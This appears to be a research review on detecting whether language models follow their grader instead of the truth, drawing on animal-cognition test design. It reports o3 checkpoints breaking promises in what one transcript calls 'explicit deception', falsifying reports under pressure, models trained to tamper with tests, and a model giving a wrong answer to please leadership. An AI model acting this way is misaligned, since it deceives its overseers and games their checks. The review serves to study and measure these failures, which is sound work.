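Studies of what animals know about one another have a similar problem with information visible during the test. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee preferred to approach hidden food if a dominant one had not seen where it was, so the subordinate seemed to know what the dominant one had seen.

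Penn and Povinelli argued in 2007 that such behaviour does not require any idea of seeing. A rival that watches food being hidden faces it with open eyes and nothing in between. A chimpanzee could learn to avoid the food then, just as it might learn to avoid food near a snake. Better staging alone doesn't solve the problem, because if a chimpanzee uses visible cues to work out what its rival can see, a simpler rule based on the same cues will produce the same behaviour.

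Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, illustrates the distinction with two imaginary chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al notices that it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has a concept of seeing, he infers a further fact, that Bert sees the predator, which explains why Bert runs away. Otherwise, Al may go directly from the visible conditions to expecting Bert to run. An observer who watches only Al's reaction can't tell which he did.

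The same difficulty affects a well-known test of whether apes understand false beliefs. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed apes videos in which a person saw an object go into a hiding place but did not see it leave the scene. Of the 29 apes that looked at either hiding place when he came back to search, most looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect the object. But as Bugnyar (2017) points out in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, an ape could make the same prediction using the rule that "agents search for things where they last saw them".

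### Barriers that look alike

Heyes proposed what became known as the *goggles test*. An animal first tries two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour, and finds that it can see through only one of them. It then meets somebody wearing one of the pairs. The wearer's posture and behaviour give no clue, so the animal must rely on its own experience of the goggles to tell whether the wearer can see.

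Researchers have adapted the test for infants, apes and dogs:

| Subjects | What they had to do | Did their own experience matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Infants aged 18 months | Follow a blindfolded adult's gaze | Yes |
| Infants aged 18 months | Anticipate where a blindfolded actor would search | Yes |
| Chimpanzees | Beg from, or follow the gaze of, a person in a visor or mask | No |
| Chimpanzees | Steal food that a competitor might be able to see | Yes |
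| Great apes of three species | Anticipate where an actor behind a barrier would search | Yes in looking time, no in first looks |
| Pet dogs | Follow a person's gaze through a screen | No |
| Pet dogs | Steal a forbidden treat that a person might be able to see | No |

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave 23 apes experience with an opaque white barrier and 24 apes experience with a mesh one that looked identical from a distance but was see-through up close. All the apes then watched the same video, in which an actor watches an object go into one of two boxes and steps behind the barrier. A costumed character moves the object to the other box, then takes it away, and the actor comes back and reaches between the boxes.

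Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object in plain view. Apes that knew it as see-through had no preference, as we would expect if they thought the actor had watched the object leave. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the result is suggestive rather than strong, because only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the critical seconds and their first looks did not differ between the groups.

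Kano and colleagues also acknowledge an explanation that does not involve understanding minds. The apes may have learned that one barrier blocks the line between a person's eyes and an object, then applied a rule about where people search when something blocks that line. This rule is more demanding than the one in the earlier experiment. A rule based only on the actor's visible behaviour would have predicted no difference between the groups, because both watched the same video.

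The dog experiments show why researchers need to check what the subjects learned. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024), Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues built a blue tunnel and a yellow one, and put a transparent screen in one and an opaque screen in the other. The dogs saw the screens from the experimenter's side of the room, then moved to the other side, where they could see only the tunnels. The experimenter hid and made chopping sounds as if preparing food. Of the 32 dogs in the main analysis, 23 went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen, where they could watch her.

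The dogs therefore remembered which screen they could see through. But when the experimenter looked down a tunnel towards a bucket on the dogs' side, they followed her gaze no more often when her screen was transparent than when it was opaque. In a second experiment, they showed no preference for stealing the treat that she could not see. Lonardo and colleagues needed the chopping check to rule out the possibility that the dogs had forgotten which screen was transparent.

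In a test of a language model, the prompt is the situation the model responds to. If a researcher gives two copies of a model different beliefs about their grader and then the same prompt, the prompt can't explain a difference between their answers.

### Writing opposite beliefs into two copies

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a method for changing what a model believes about its grader. They *fine-tuned* copies of a model, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of documents. These were invented memos, articles, transcripts and manuals from a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to one coding style. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the copies might simply imitate that behavior.

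Their first version, which changed beliefs about one authority at a time, failed. They tested it on a model organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership, using documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required a certain style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that leadership would want its code to comply. A model whose goal is to help users could similarly treat a grader's preference as a clue to what users like.

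They therefore gave each copy two opposing beliefs. The first copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The second learned the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions at rate $R_1$ and the second at rate $R_2$, then $R_1 - R_2$ is positive when the model sides with the grader. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users.

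The other features were single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a right answer, so the experiment measures the evaluator's influence without any difference in truth. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

This gap measures how much more the grader matters than its rival, but not how much either matters by itself. Suppose the model's usual log-odds of writing comprehensions are $b$, and the preferences of the grader and users pull them by $g$ and $u$. The two copies then have log-odds of $b+g-u$ and $b-g+u$, so $\Delta = 2(g-u)$. The gap is zero if the model ignores both preferences or weighs them equally, and it can grow because the grader's influence rises or the users' influence falls. Comparing the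 grader with several rivals helps, especially if one of them is European Union law, which Højmark and colleagues chose because they expected it to have little influence on coding.

### Models with known loyalties

To test whether the method detects what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly published OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they instructed the model to serve one authority in tasks where the three wanted different things, and kept the runs where it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained the copy on the edited runs.

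On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority in every comparison. In the comparison between the grader and users, for instance, the model trained to please graders had an 81-percentage-point gap in its use of comprehensions. On three other kinds of coding task, the models trained to please graders and leadership also gave the expected results, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

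Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour graders, and this copy named its intended authority less often than the others when asked directly (82%, against 94% and 99%). But on new tasks similar to those it was trained on, it took the action its authority wanted 72% of the time, slightly more often than the other two. Its training may not have carried over to coding style. Either way, a researcher who didn't know how the model had been trained could have drawn the wrong conclusion from three of the four kinds of task.

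### Coding style during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 training run. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, covering every pair of authorities, every style feature and both assignments of preferences. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of its three rivals grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

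The average conceals some variation between tasks. Højmark and colleagues calculated the probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

| Task | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Coding with a promise to keep | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 17% | 89% | over 99% |
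| Longer programming exercises | 66% | 81% | 60% |
| Average of all 14 tasks | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

These probabilities account for chance variation in the answers, but not for variation from using new documents or repeating the training. In a separate check on a smaller model, five copies fine-tuned on different samples of documents wrote comprehensions between 82% and 86% of the time. The similar rates are reassuring, although any two samples shared more than four-fifths of their documents.

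The gap might have grown because the late checkpoint remembered the documents better. It mentioned their contents more often. In the longest fifth of transcripts from ten of the tasks, the rate rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only transcripts that correctly recalled a preference, and the average gap still grew against every rival. But on each of those ten tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's transcripts passed this filter, so the comparison depends on very few early transcripts. Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation, because the late checkpoint also had the larger gap among transcripts of similar length.

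A harder problem is that a grader's preference can be evidence about quality. In one of the documents, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of Python expertise, and solutions that use them pass 96% of quality checks. A model trying to write good code could reasonably take this into account, much as it might rely on a knowledgeable user. The documents about users and leadership give other reasons, such as community consensus and company policy. Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between documents can't explain a change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint trained on the same ones. But training might have made the model prioritize code quality more, and so give more weight to the evidence of quality in the grader document.

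### Keeping or breaking a promise

The next experiment is harder to explain by a concern for good code. The model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor grants access only if it promises never to use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model to believe that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another to believe the reverse. Each condition had about 300 transcripts.

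| Promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The difference in log-odds is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. In a selected transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasons that its responses are usually graded on completing the task, and calls its plan "explicit deception". It then makes the promise and breaks it.

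The copy with the 9% rate nearly always kept its promise even though it believed that leadership wanted the task finished, so it wasn't being honest out of obedience to the developer. Someone who saw only this copy might have concluded that the late checkpoint was more trustworthy than the early one.

Both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises below what it had been before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general. This doesn't explain the difference between the copies, because both sets discussed honesty. However, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise in about 87% of cases before fine-tuning, close to the 87% measured afterward. So the experiment shows that a belief about the grader could make the model keep its promise more often, but not that such a belief made it break its promise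 more often. The model may have assumed all along that graders reward finished tasks.

In a second task, the model had to submit regulatory reports and was put under pressure to falsify them. The difference between the copies was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. Both checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the rates don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

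### After training that rewarded cheating

Models that have learned to cheat on tests provide another check. Learning only a narrow trick, such as editing the test file, would give a model no reason to switch between loops and comprehensions to suit a grader. If the model had instead learned to do whatever graders reward, its coding style should follow their preferences more closely than it did before it learned to cheat.

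Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests, and both learned to modify the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and to the originals. On short Python functions, the average gap in the use of comprehensions, across all three rivals to the grader, was:

| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
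|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the increase suggests that the training taught the models something broader than test tampering. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b was the more reward-seeking of the two models. Kimi's lower figure is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company. On the task that involved keeping a promise, Kimi's effects were small or in the opposite direction, with wide margins of error.

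### Whether the beliefs took hold

A small gap could mean that a model ignores its grader's preferences, or that the fine-tuning failed to change its beliefs about them. Højmark and colleagues therefore asked the fine-tuned o3 checkpoints which authority preferred which style. All of them answered accurately, which suggests that the fine-tuning had changed their beliefs.

A model that can state a fact when asked may not use it during a task. In their written reasoning on coding tasks, the checkpoints hardly ever mentioned the rival's preferences and mentioned the grader's much more often. This partly defeats the purpose of teaching two opposing beliefs, because a model that recalls only the grader's preference may assume that users share it and follow the grader in order to help them. The transcript about the broken promise is better evidence because the model recalled both sides.

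Besides changing a model's beliefs, fine-tuning can weaken the loyalties it is supposed to measure. Before fine-tuning, the three models with known loyalties took the action their own authority wanted in 67% to 72% of test cases. Afterwards, the averages fell to between 37% and 46%, although each model still favoured its own authority over the other two. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably, and they warn that if it finds no reward-seeking in an unfamiliar model, the reason might only be a poor set-up.

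A capable model might notice that someone had planted the belief. The researchers used automated graders to search about 80,000 transcripts for signs of this, then read the most suspicious ones. They found one case, in which a model trained to cheat wondered whether the information about grading was "a red herring". The search could detect only doubts that a model wrote down, and the researchers didn't measure how many of these the automated graders missed.

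The models sometimes suspected a test. In one transcript, an o3 checkpoint guessed that the task was meant to show whether it would put code quality ahead of its promise. Removing the grader's preference from the prompt hides the comparison between the two copies, but a model can still notice that the task is odd. A copy that recalls both beliefs is also as aware of the conflict as if the prompt had described it.

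### From preferences to facts

A model might adopt any harmless style its grader likes, such as a type of quotation mark, and still refuse to say that buggy code is correct. The broken promises and falsified reports are closer to lying about the code, but in both cases the model also had a task to finish or a penalty to avoid.

The most direct evidence came from a memory check by Højmark and colleagues. They took the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European Union law prefers comprehensions and leadership prefers loops. When they asked what the law prefers, it answered correctly only 31% of the time. In a third of its answers, it confused the two preferences. In 18%, it recalled both correctly, considered what leadership would want to hear, and answered "loops". When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the documents about the law alone, it answered correctly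 every time. So the model sometimes recalled the right answer and then gave a wrong one to suit leadership, although it had been trained to please them.

The method could test factual answers more directly. One copy would be trained on documents in which the grader's answer key marks a particular true claim as correct, and the other on documents in which the key marks it as incorrect. The experimenter would then ask both copies the same plain question and measure the evaluator effect as the difference between their answers. Unlike with a coding style, though, fine-tuning could change what the model believes about the fact being tested. A model trained on documents in which the key rejects a true claim might come to believe that the claim is false, and its wrong answer would then be honest. To rule this out, the experimenter would need evidence of the model's beliefs other than its answers.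 Researchers look for such evidence in "quirky" models, which are trained to give false answers in particular contexts.

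## Transfer to questions the evaluator cannot judge

Developers most want truthful answers to questions that nobody can check, so experimenters cannot score those answers directly. In a transfer test, an experimenter imitates this situation by training a model on questions its evaluator judges correctly, then testing it on questions that the evaluator gets wrong but the experimenter can answer. Animal researchers have long used transfer tests and have found several ways the results can mislead.

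### The first answers to new items

An animal that chooses correctly among familiar items may have learned a rule or memorized each item. New items can show which, but only until the animal learns the answers to those too. *Structure learning in action* describes Harlow's experiments, in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which earned a reward. After a block of trials, two new objects replaced them. Experienced monkeys could only guess on the first trial with a new pair, but they were right more than 95% of the time on the second. Their average over the first ten trials would be about 90%, even though they started without knowing which object earned the reward.

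In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011) gave five capuchins a harder problem. A monkey saw a sample picture whose icons were either identical or different, and earned food by choosing whichever of two other pictures showed the same relation. The first set had only four pictures, and the three monkeys that mastered it needed 11,639 trials on average. When the researchers introduced new sets of four, no monkey reached the required 80% in the first two sessions. The monkeys seem to have learned each set item by item, reaching 80% only with more practice. Their final scores alone would have suggested that they had grasped the concept.

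The researchers then used sets of 288 pictures and never repeated a picture within a session, so a monkey could not learn the answer for a picture from a reward and use it later in the session. One monkey, Roberta, reached about 70% after 21,888 trials. On new pictures she scored between 66% and 68%, depending on the number of icons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest result from one of five monkeys, but it is better evidence of a concept than the 80% scores on the small sets.

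Another solution is to make the feedback uninformative. In *Digital embryos*, researchers rewarded eight pigeons on test trials regardless of what they chose. The birds were right on 91.8% of trials with familiar items and 91.4% with new ones.

The choice of new items also matters. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that a pigeon trained on some colours may succeed with others because they look similar, without having learned a general rule. But pigeons are wary of new things, so a bird that has learned the rule may still do badly at first.

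### Training where the evaluator is right

Every answer from a language model can be a first trial if the experimenter stops adjusting the model before the test and asks each question in a fresh conversation. The greater risk is that the model has already seen the questions in its training text. The experimenter can avoid this by writing the questions after training has ended.

In the code review example, the test would include the subtle bugs that were missing from training. Before the test, the experimenter records the true answer and the evaluator's answer to each question, and writes down what each hypothesis predicts:

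| Hypothesis | Evaluator right | Evaluator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model tracks the truth and can find the answer | Right | Right |
| It tracks the truth but has to guess on hard questions | Right on easy questions | Right about half the time on yes-or-no questions |
| It tracks the evaluator | Right | Wrong, with the evaluator's answer |
| The same features mislead it and the evaluator | Right | Wrong, with the evaluator's answer |

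The order matters because, once a model has given a wrong answer, it is easy to imagine an evaluator who would have accepted it. The hypotheses in the last two rows predict the same results, so telling them apart requires further controls.

### How the experimenter knows the answer

Reference answers have to come from a better source than the evaluator. There are five main options:

| Source | What it covers | How it can go wrong |
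|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | Formally stated claims about mathematics or programs | The formal statement may not match the question |
| Facts fixed by construction | Simulations, programs and staged scenes | A model may behave differently in artificial settings |
| Events resolved later | Forecasts and predictions | The outcome may be a matter of luck |
| Withheld measurements | Facts that an instrument recorded | The instrument may be faulty |
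| Better-informed experts | Medicine, law and other fields with few formal checks | The experts may share the evaluator's mistakes |

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. How convincing an argument sounds might mislead a human evaluator, but it doesn't affect the checker's verdict. However, failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false. For a suspected bug, the experimenter may not need a proof, since one input that produces the wrong output shows that the bug exists.

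Some facts become observable only later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Galle found it in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. When a model makes a forecast, nobody knows the outcome yet, so the outcome can't have been in the training data. However, well-judged forecasts of 80% will still be wrong a fifth of the time, so the experimenter needs many of them. The evaluator must also commit to a judgment before the event, since people may judge a forecast differently once they know the result.

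An experimenter can get an answer sooner by using a measurement withheld from the model and its developers. In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, the reports that the model and developers see contain no sunshine readings. If a weather station had recorded the sunshine without sharing the readings with them, the experimenter could use those readings to score the model's guesses.

Experts cover the widest range of questions but are the least independent source. A security specialist may notice a bug that the engineer missed, or may have learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook. Experts should give their answers without seeing those of the evaluator or the model.

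### What a faulty reference does to the result

Random errors in the reference answers can make a truthful model look as if it sometimes follows the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator is wrong on 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the reference is wrong on a random 5%. The experimenter will correctly identify about 285 conflict trials, but will also count about 35 false ones, in which the evaluator is right and the reference is wrong. A truthful model will therefore score only 285 out of 320 on these trials, or 89%.

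The problem is much worse when the evaluator is good. If the evaluator is wrong on only 20 questions, the same reference gives 19 real conflict trials and 49 false ones. A perfectly truthful model will score 28% on these trials and appear to follow the evaluator. Rechecking the apparent conflict trials against an independent source is therefore much more useful than rechecking a random sample of questions.

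Errors that the reference shares with the evaluator have the opposite effect. Suppose the reference repeats 200 of the evaluator's 300 mistakes and is otherwise right. A truthful model will match it on 800 of the 1,000 questions, but a model that always copies the evaluator will match it on 900, so the experimenter will conclude that the copier is more accurate.

Adding more evaluators and studying their disagreements can't expose a mistake they all make. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified kind of learner. The paper constructs two worlds and two supervisors who give the same answers in both, so even unlimited data can't distinguish the worlds without true labels. Yet a student trained on the first supervisor's answers does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. The number of true labels needed depends on which differences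 between the supervisors' students remain unresolved, so a fairly small set may be enough.

### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the imaginary diamond vault into short programs whose facts the researchers controlled. In each program, a list stands for the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the list or the code around it, and three checks then report the vault's shine, its hardness and a text description of its contents. The diamond is safe if it is still in the list at the end.

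In the easy programs, the checks are always right. Harder programs can include tampering. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code has already forced the other two checks to report a diamond. The checks take the place of the evaluator, and the easy programs are all concordant trials.

Roger and colleagues tested this on harder programs in which all the checks passed. They measured how often a model rated a program with the diamond still present higher than one without it. A model that followed only the checks would score 0.5, because the checks pass in both cases, and a model that always recognized the theft would score 1. Several techniques did better than simple fine-tuning, but none did as well as training on the true labels.

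Another of their datasets asks whether a function is correct. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, but it still passes both of its tests, $1+1=2$ and $2+2=4$. All the techniques scored poorly on this dataset. Roger and colleagues consider the main reason to be that the models had trouble predicting both the test results and the true answers. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models were following the tests.

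A third dataset shows the danger of taking the reference from the same source as the evaluator's judgment. It contains stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to forge the bank records instead. GPT-4 supplied both labels, predicting what an auditor would find and whether the company would really have the money. If GPT-4 got a story wrong, the same error could have affected both labels and hidden a conflict trial. Some classifiers trained on the simple stories scored well below 0.5, so they ranked the forgeries above the real profits. Following the auditor would have given 0.5, so these classifiers had learned something else that was misleading.

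### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Also in 2023, researchers at OpenAI used small models as stand-ins for human evaluators. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels, then have it label new questions. It makes mistakes.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels, to estimate how well it could do.

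They measured how much of the gap between the small model and the third model the student closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

For example, in an image recognition test, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or about 42%.

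The median recovery on language tasks was about 25% with the largest student and smallest supervisor. It rose to nearly 80% with an added training term that reinforced the student's confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

This design includes the supervisor's mistakes in the training data and rewards the student for copying them, unlike the design that trains only where the evaluator is right. Even so, students nearly always did better than their supervisors. They also copied some mistakes. Many agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some of the supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the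 training data.

Students copied their supervisors much more when the researchers made copying easy. Each prompt included a sentence giving the supervisor's judgment of whether the answer was correct, then asked for the student's own. Average recovery fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the same tasks without that sentence. Students had outperformed their supervisors on the original tasks, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why these students did no better than theirs.

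Burns and colleagues warn that copying the evaluator's judgment may be easier for future models than for the student models they tested. A model trained on human writing may already be good at predicting human judgments, whereas those students may have had no easy way to predict a smaller model's mistakes.

### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose an evaluator is wrong on 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a model is wrong on 250. If their mistakes were independent, the number of questions both got wrong would be about

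$$1{,}000 \times 0.30 \times 0.25 = 75.$$

Chance alone would rarely move this number outside the range from 62 to 88. Now suppose the experimenter finds that both were wrong on 230:

| Model's correct answers | Evaluator right (700) | Evaluator wrong (300) |
|---|---|---|
| If mistakes are independent | 525 (75%) | 225 (75%) |
| If they share 230 mistakes | 680 (97%) | 70 (23%) |

The model's overall accuracy is 75% in both cases, higher than the evaluator's 70%. A model can therefore outperform its evaluator while repeating most of the evaluator's mistakes. If half the true answers in each group are "yes", the formulas from the two-by-two design give an evaluator effect of 0.74 and a truth effect of 0.20.

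Guessing can't explain the 23%, because a model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time. The questions could explain it, though. Suppose 260 of them contain a trap that misleads the evaluator 94% of the time and, independently, misleads the model 94% of the time. Each gets about 244 of these questions wrong, and they share about $260 \times 0.94 \times 0.94 \approx 230$ of those mistakes. If the evaluator also makes 56 mistakes on the other questions and the model makes 6, the totals are again 300 and 250. The pattern is the same even though the model has learned nothing about the evaluator.

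### Copied mistakes or shared traps

A *control model* that never learned from the evaluator's labels can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the control also makes 250 mistakes. If it shares 225 of them with the evaluator, the traps are probably responsible for the overlap. If it shares only 90, it is right on 70% of the questions the evaluator gets wrong, compared with 23% for the trained model. In that case, the training must have made a difference.

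If the training questions include only those the evaluator judged correctly, the evaluator's labels are the true labels, so a copy trained on true labels for the same questions cannot serve as a control. The experimenter can instead test the model as it was before this training, to see which mistakes it already made, or train a copy on true labels that also cover the harder kinds of questions, to see what the model could learn to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the first approach. It compares supervisors with students they have not yet trained, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. According to Li and Cai, its results show that a student's improvement depends on how well its knowledge complements the supervisor's, not only on the supervisor's accuracy.

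Questions with several wrong options provide further evidence, because a model and evaluator that are both wrong can still give different answers, which is impossible on a yes-or-no question. If both are wrong on 230 five-option questions and the model's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong options, their answers should match on only about 58. A match on 200 would be hard to attribute to difficulty alone.

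Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across the options, though. If one wrong option accounts for 70% of all errors and the other three account for 10% each, two parties that answer independently and are both wrong would pick the same option $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 52\%$ of the time, or on about 120 of the 230 questions. The experimenter can estimate the actual match rate by counting how often the control model, when wrong, picks the evaluator's wrong option.

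Experimenters can also place the mistakes in a pattern that no trap would produce. Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed which questions had them. Students often kept improving throughout training when the labels were reversed on random questions, but they learned the mistakes quickly when the labels were reversed on the longest questions. A question's length is no reason to reverse its answer, so the students must have learned this pattern from the labels.

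More recent work tries to predict which of a supervisor's mistakes a student will copy. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the two models' internal representations of the same inputs. The student tends to repeat the supervisor's mistakes where these representations overlap in a particular way, and a smaller overlap predicts better results. Li and Cai reach a similar conclusion mathematically for simple learners. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. An evaluator's accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how much harm its mistakes will do in training.

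Removing the mistakes from training is also only a partial solution. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that strong models fitted their supervisors' wrong labels, but that simply filtering out those labels could lower the quality of the remaining questions and weaken results on hard ones. A transfer test that trains only on questions the evaluator judges correctly has the same problem, because those questions tend to be easy.

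### Failure on hard questions

Training on easy questions may simply not prepare a model for hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this using the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They estimated the difficulty $\beta$ of each question and the ability $\theta$ of each model with a formula from educational testing:

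$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels of difficulty, using a scale on which a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one point higher. They trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original. Burns and colleagues had seen something similar in chess, where training on easy puzzles with correct solutions gave no improvement on hard ones. The chess models had no evaluator mistakes to learn, so a drop in accuracy on hard questions isn't by itself evidence that a model is following its evaluator's judgment.

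Questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and their own estimates of difficulty for models. An experimenter can therefore look for questions that are easy for models but that human evaluators get wrong, and compare them with equally easy questions that the evaluators get right. If the model does much worse on the first group, difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap.

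This matching can also hide the effect it is meant to reveal. If most of the models used to estimate difficulty follow human judgment, they will fail on the questions people get wrong, and those questions will look hard. The experimenter will then compare them with hard questions that people get right, and may find no difference. Estimating difficulty with models that haven't been trained on human ratings would reduce this risk, though such models may still have learned common mistakes from human writing.

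A model may also fail because of how the question is presented. Voudouris and colleagues describe a test in which an experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen and leaves the reward behind the screen. Dogs often fail to find it. Early researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, but later work suggested that the dogs were following the container. Language models have had trouble adding large numbers partly because they process several digits as a single unit, and they do much better when researchers reduce this grouping. Training can matter as much as presentation. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reports that pigeons transferred what they had learned to new items as well as monkeys did, but only after researchers made them respond 20 times to each sample and trained them with three items instead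 of two.

It therefore helps to test the same ability without asking for a verdict. In the code review example, the experimenter could ask the model, in a separate conversation, for an input that makes the function fail. If it finds one, it has the skill to find the bug, even if it approves the same code in a review. The request hints that there is a bug, which makes the task easier, so the experimenter should repeat the review with a neutral instruction to look for failing inputs first. If the model then rejects the code, it may only have been careless before. If it finds the failing input and still approves the code, evaluator-tracking becomes a much better explanation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise stresses the need to know whether a strong model already has the right answer when improving weak supervision.

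Even with true labels for the easy questions, a method can follow someone's opinion on the hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for getting true answers from a model using labels only for easy questions, or no labels at all. The task was to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions to each problem, chosen at random, most techniques lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The mathematics was the same each time, so its difficulty can't explain why the character's opinion lowered accuracy more.

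In a second test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the techniques gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues could detect this only because they had the true labels. They warn that the same failure could go unnoticed on questions that nobody can check.

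## Checking internal representations on conflict trials

A model that approves code with a subtle bug may have missed the bug, or it may have registered the bug and approved the code anyway. The verdict is the same in both cases. Separately asking the model for an input that makes the function fail can help tell them apart, but an evaluator judges that answer too. A model that always gives the answer an ordinary engineer would give might say it can't find such an input, even if it registered the bug.

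The model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, may differ consistently between buggy code and sound code that look equally good to the engineer. If they do, the activations contain information about the bug that the model's verdict doesn't reflect, so a failure to detect the bug is a poor explanation for the wrong answer. Activations can't reveal a bug that the model hasn't detected in any form.

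### Training a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each piece of text. To train a truth probe, an experimenter runs the model on statements known to be true or false, records the list $h$ at one layer, and looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model itself doesn't change. The weights define a direction among the activations, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction.

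Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the probe scored every false statement above every true one. Such a probe still separates true statements from false ones, since reversing its scores would make it perfect.

### Two labels that always agree

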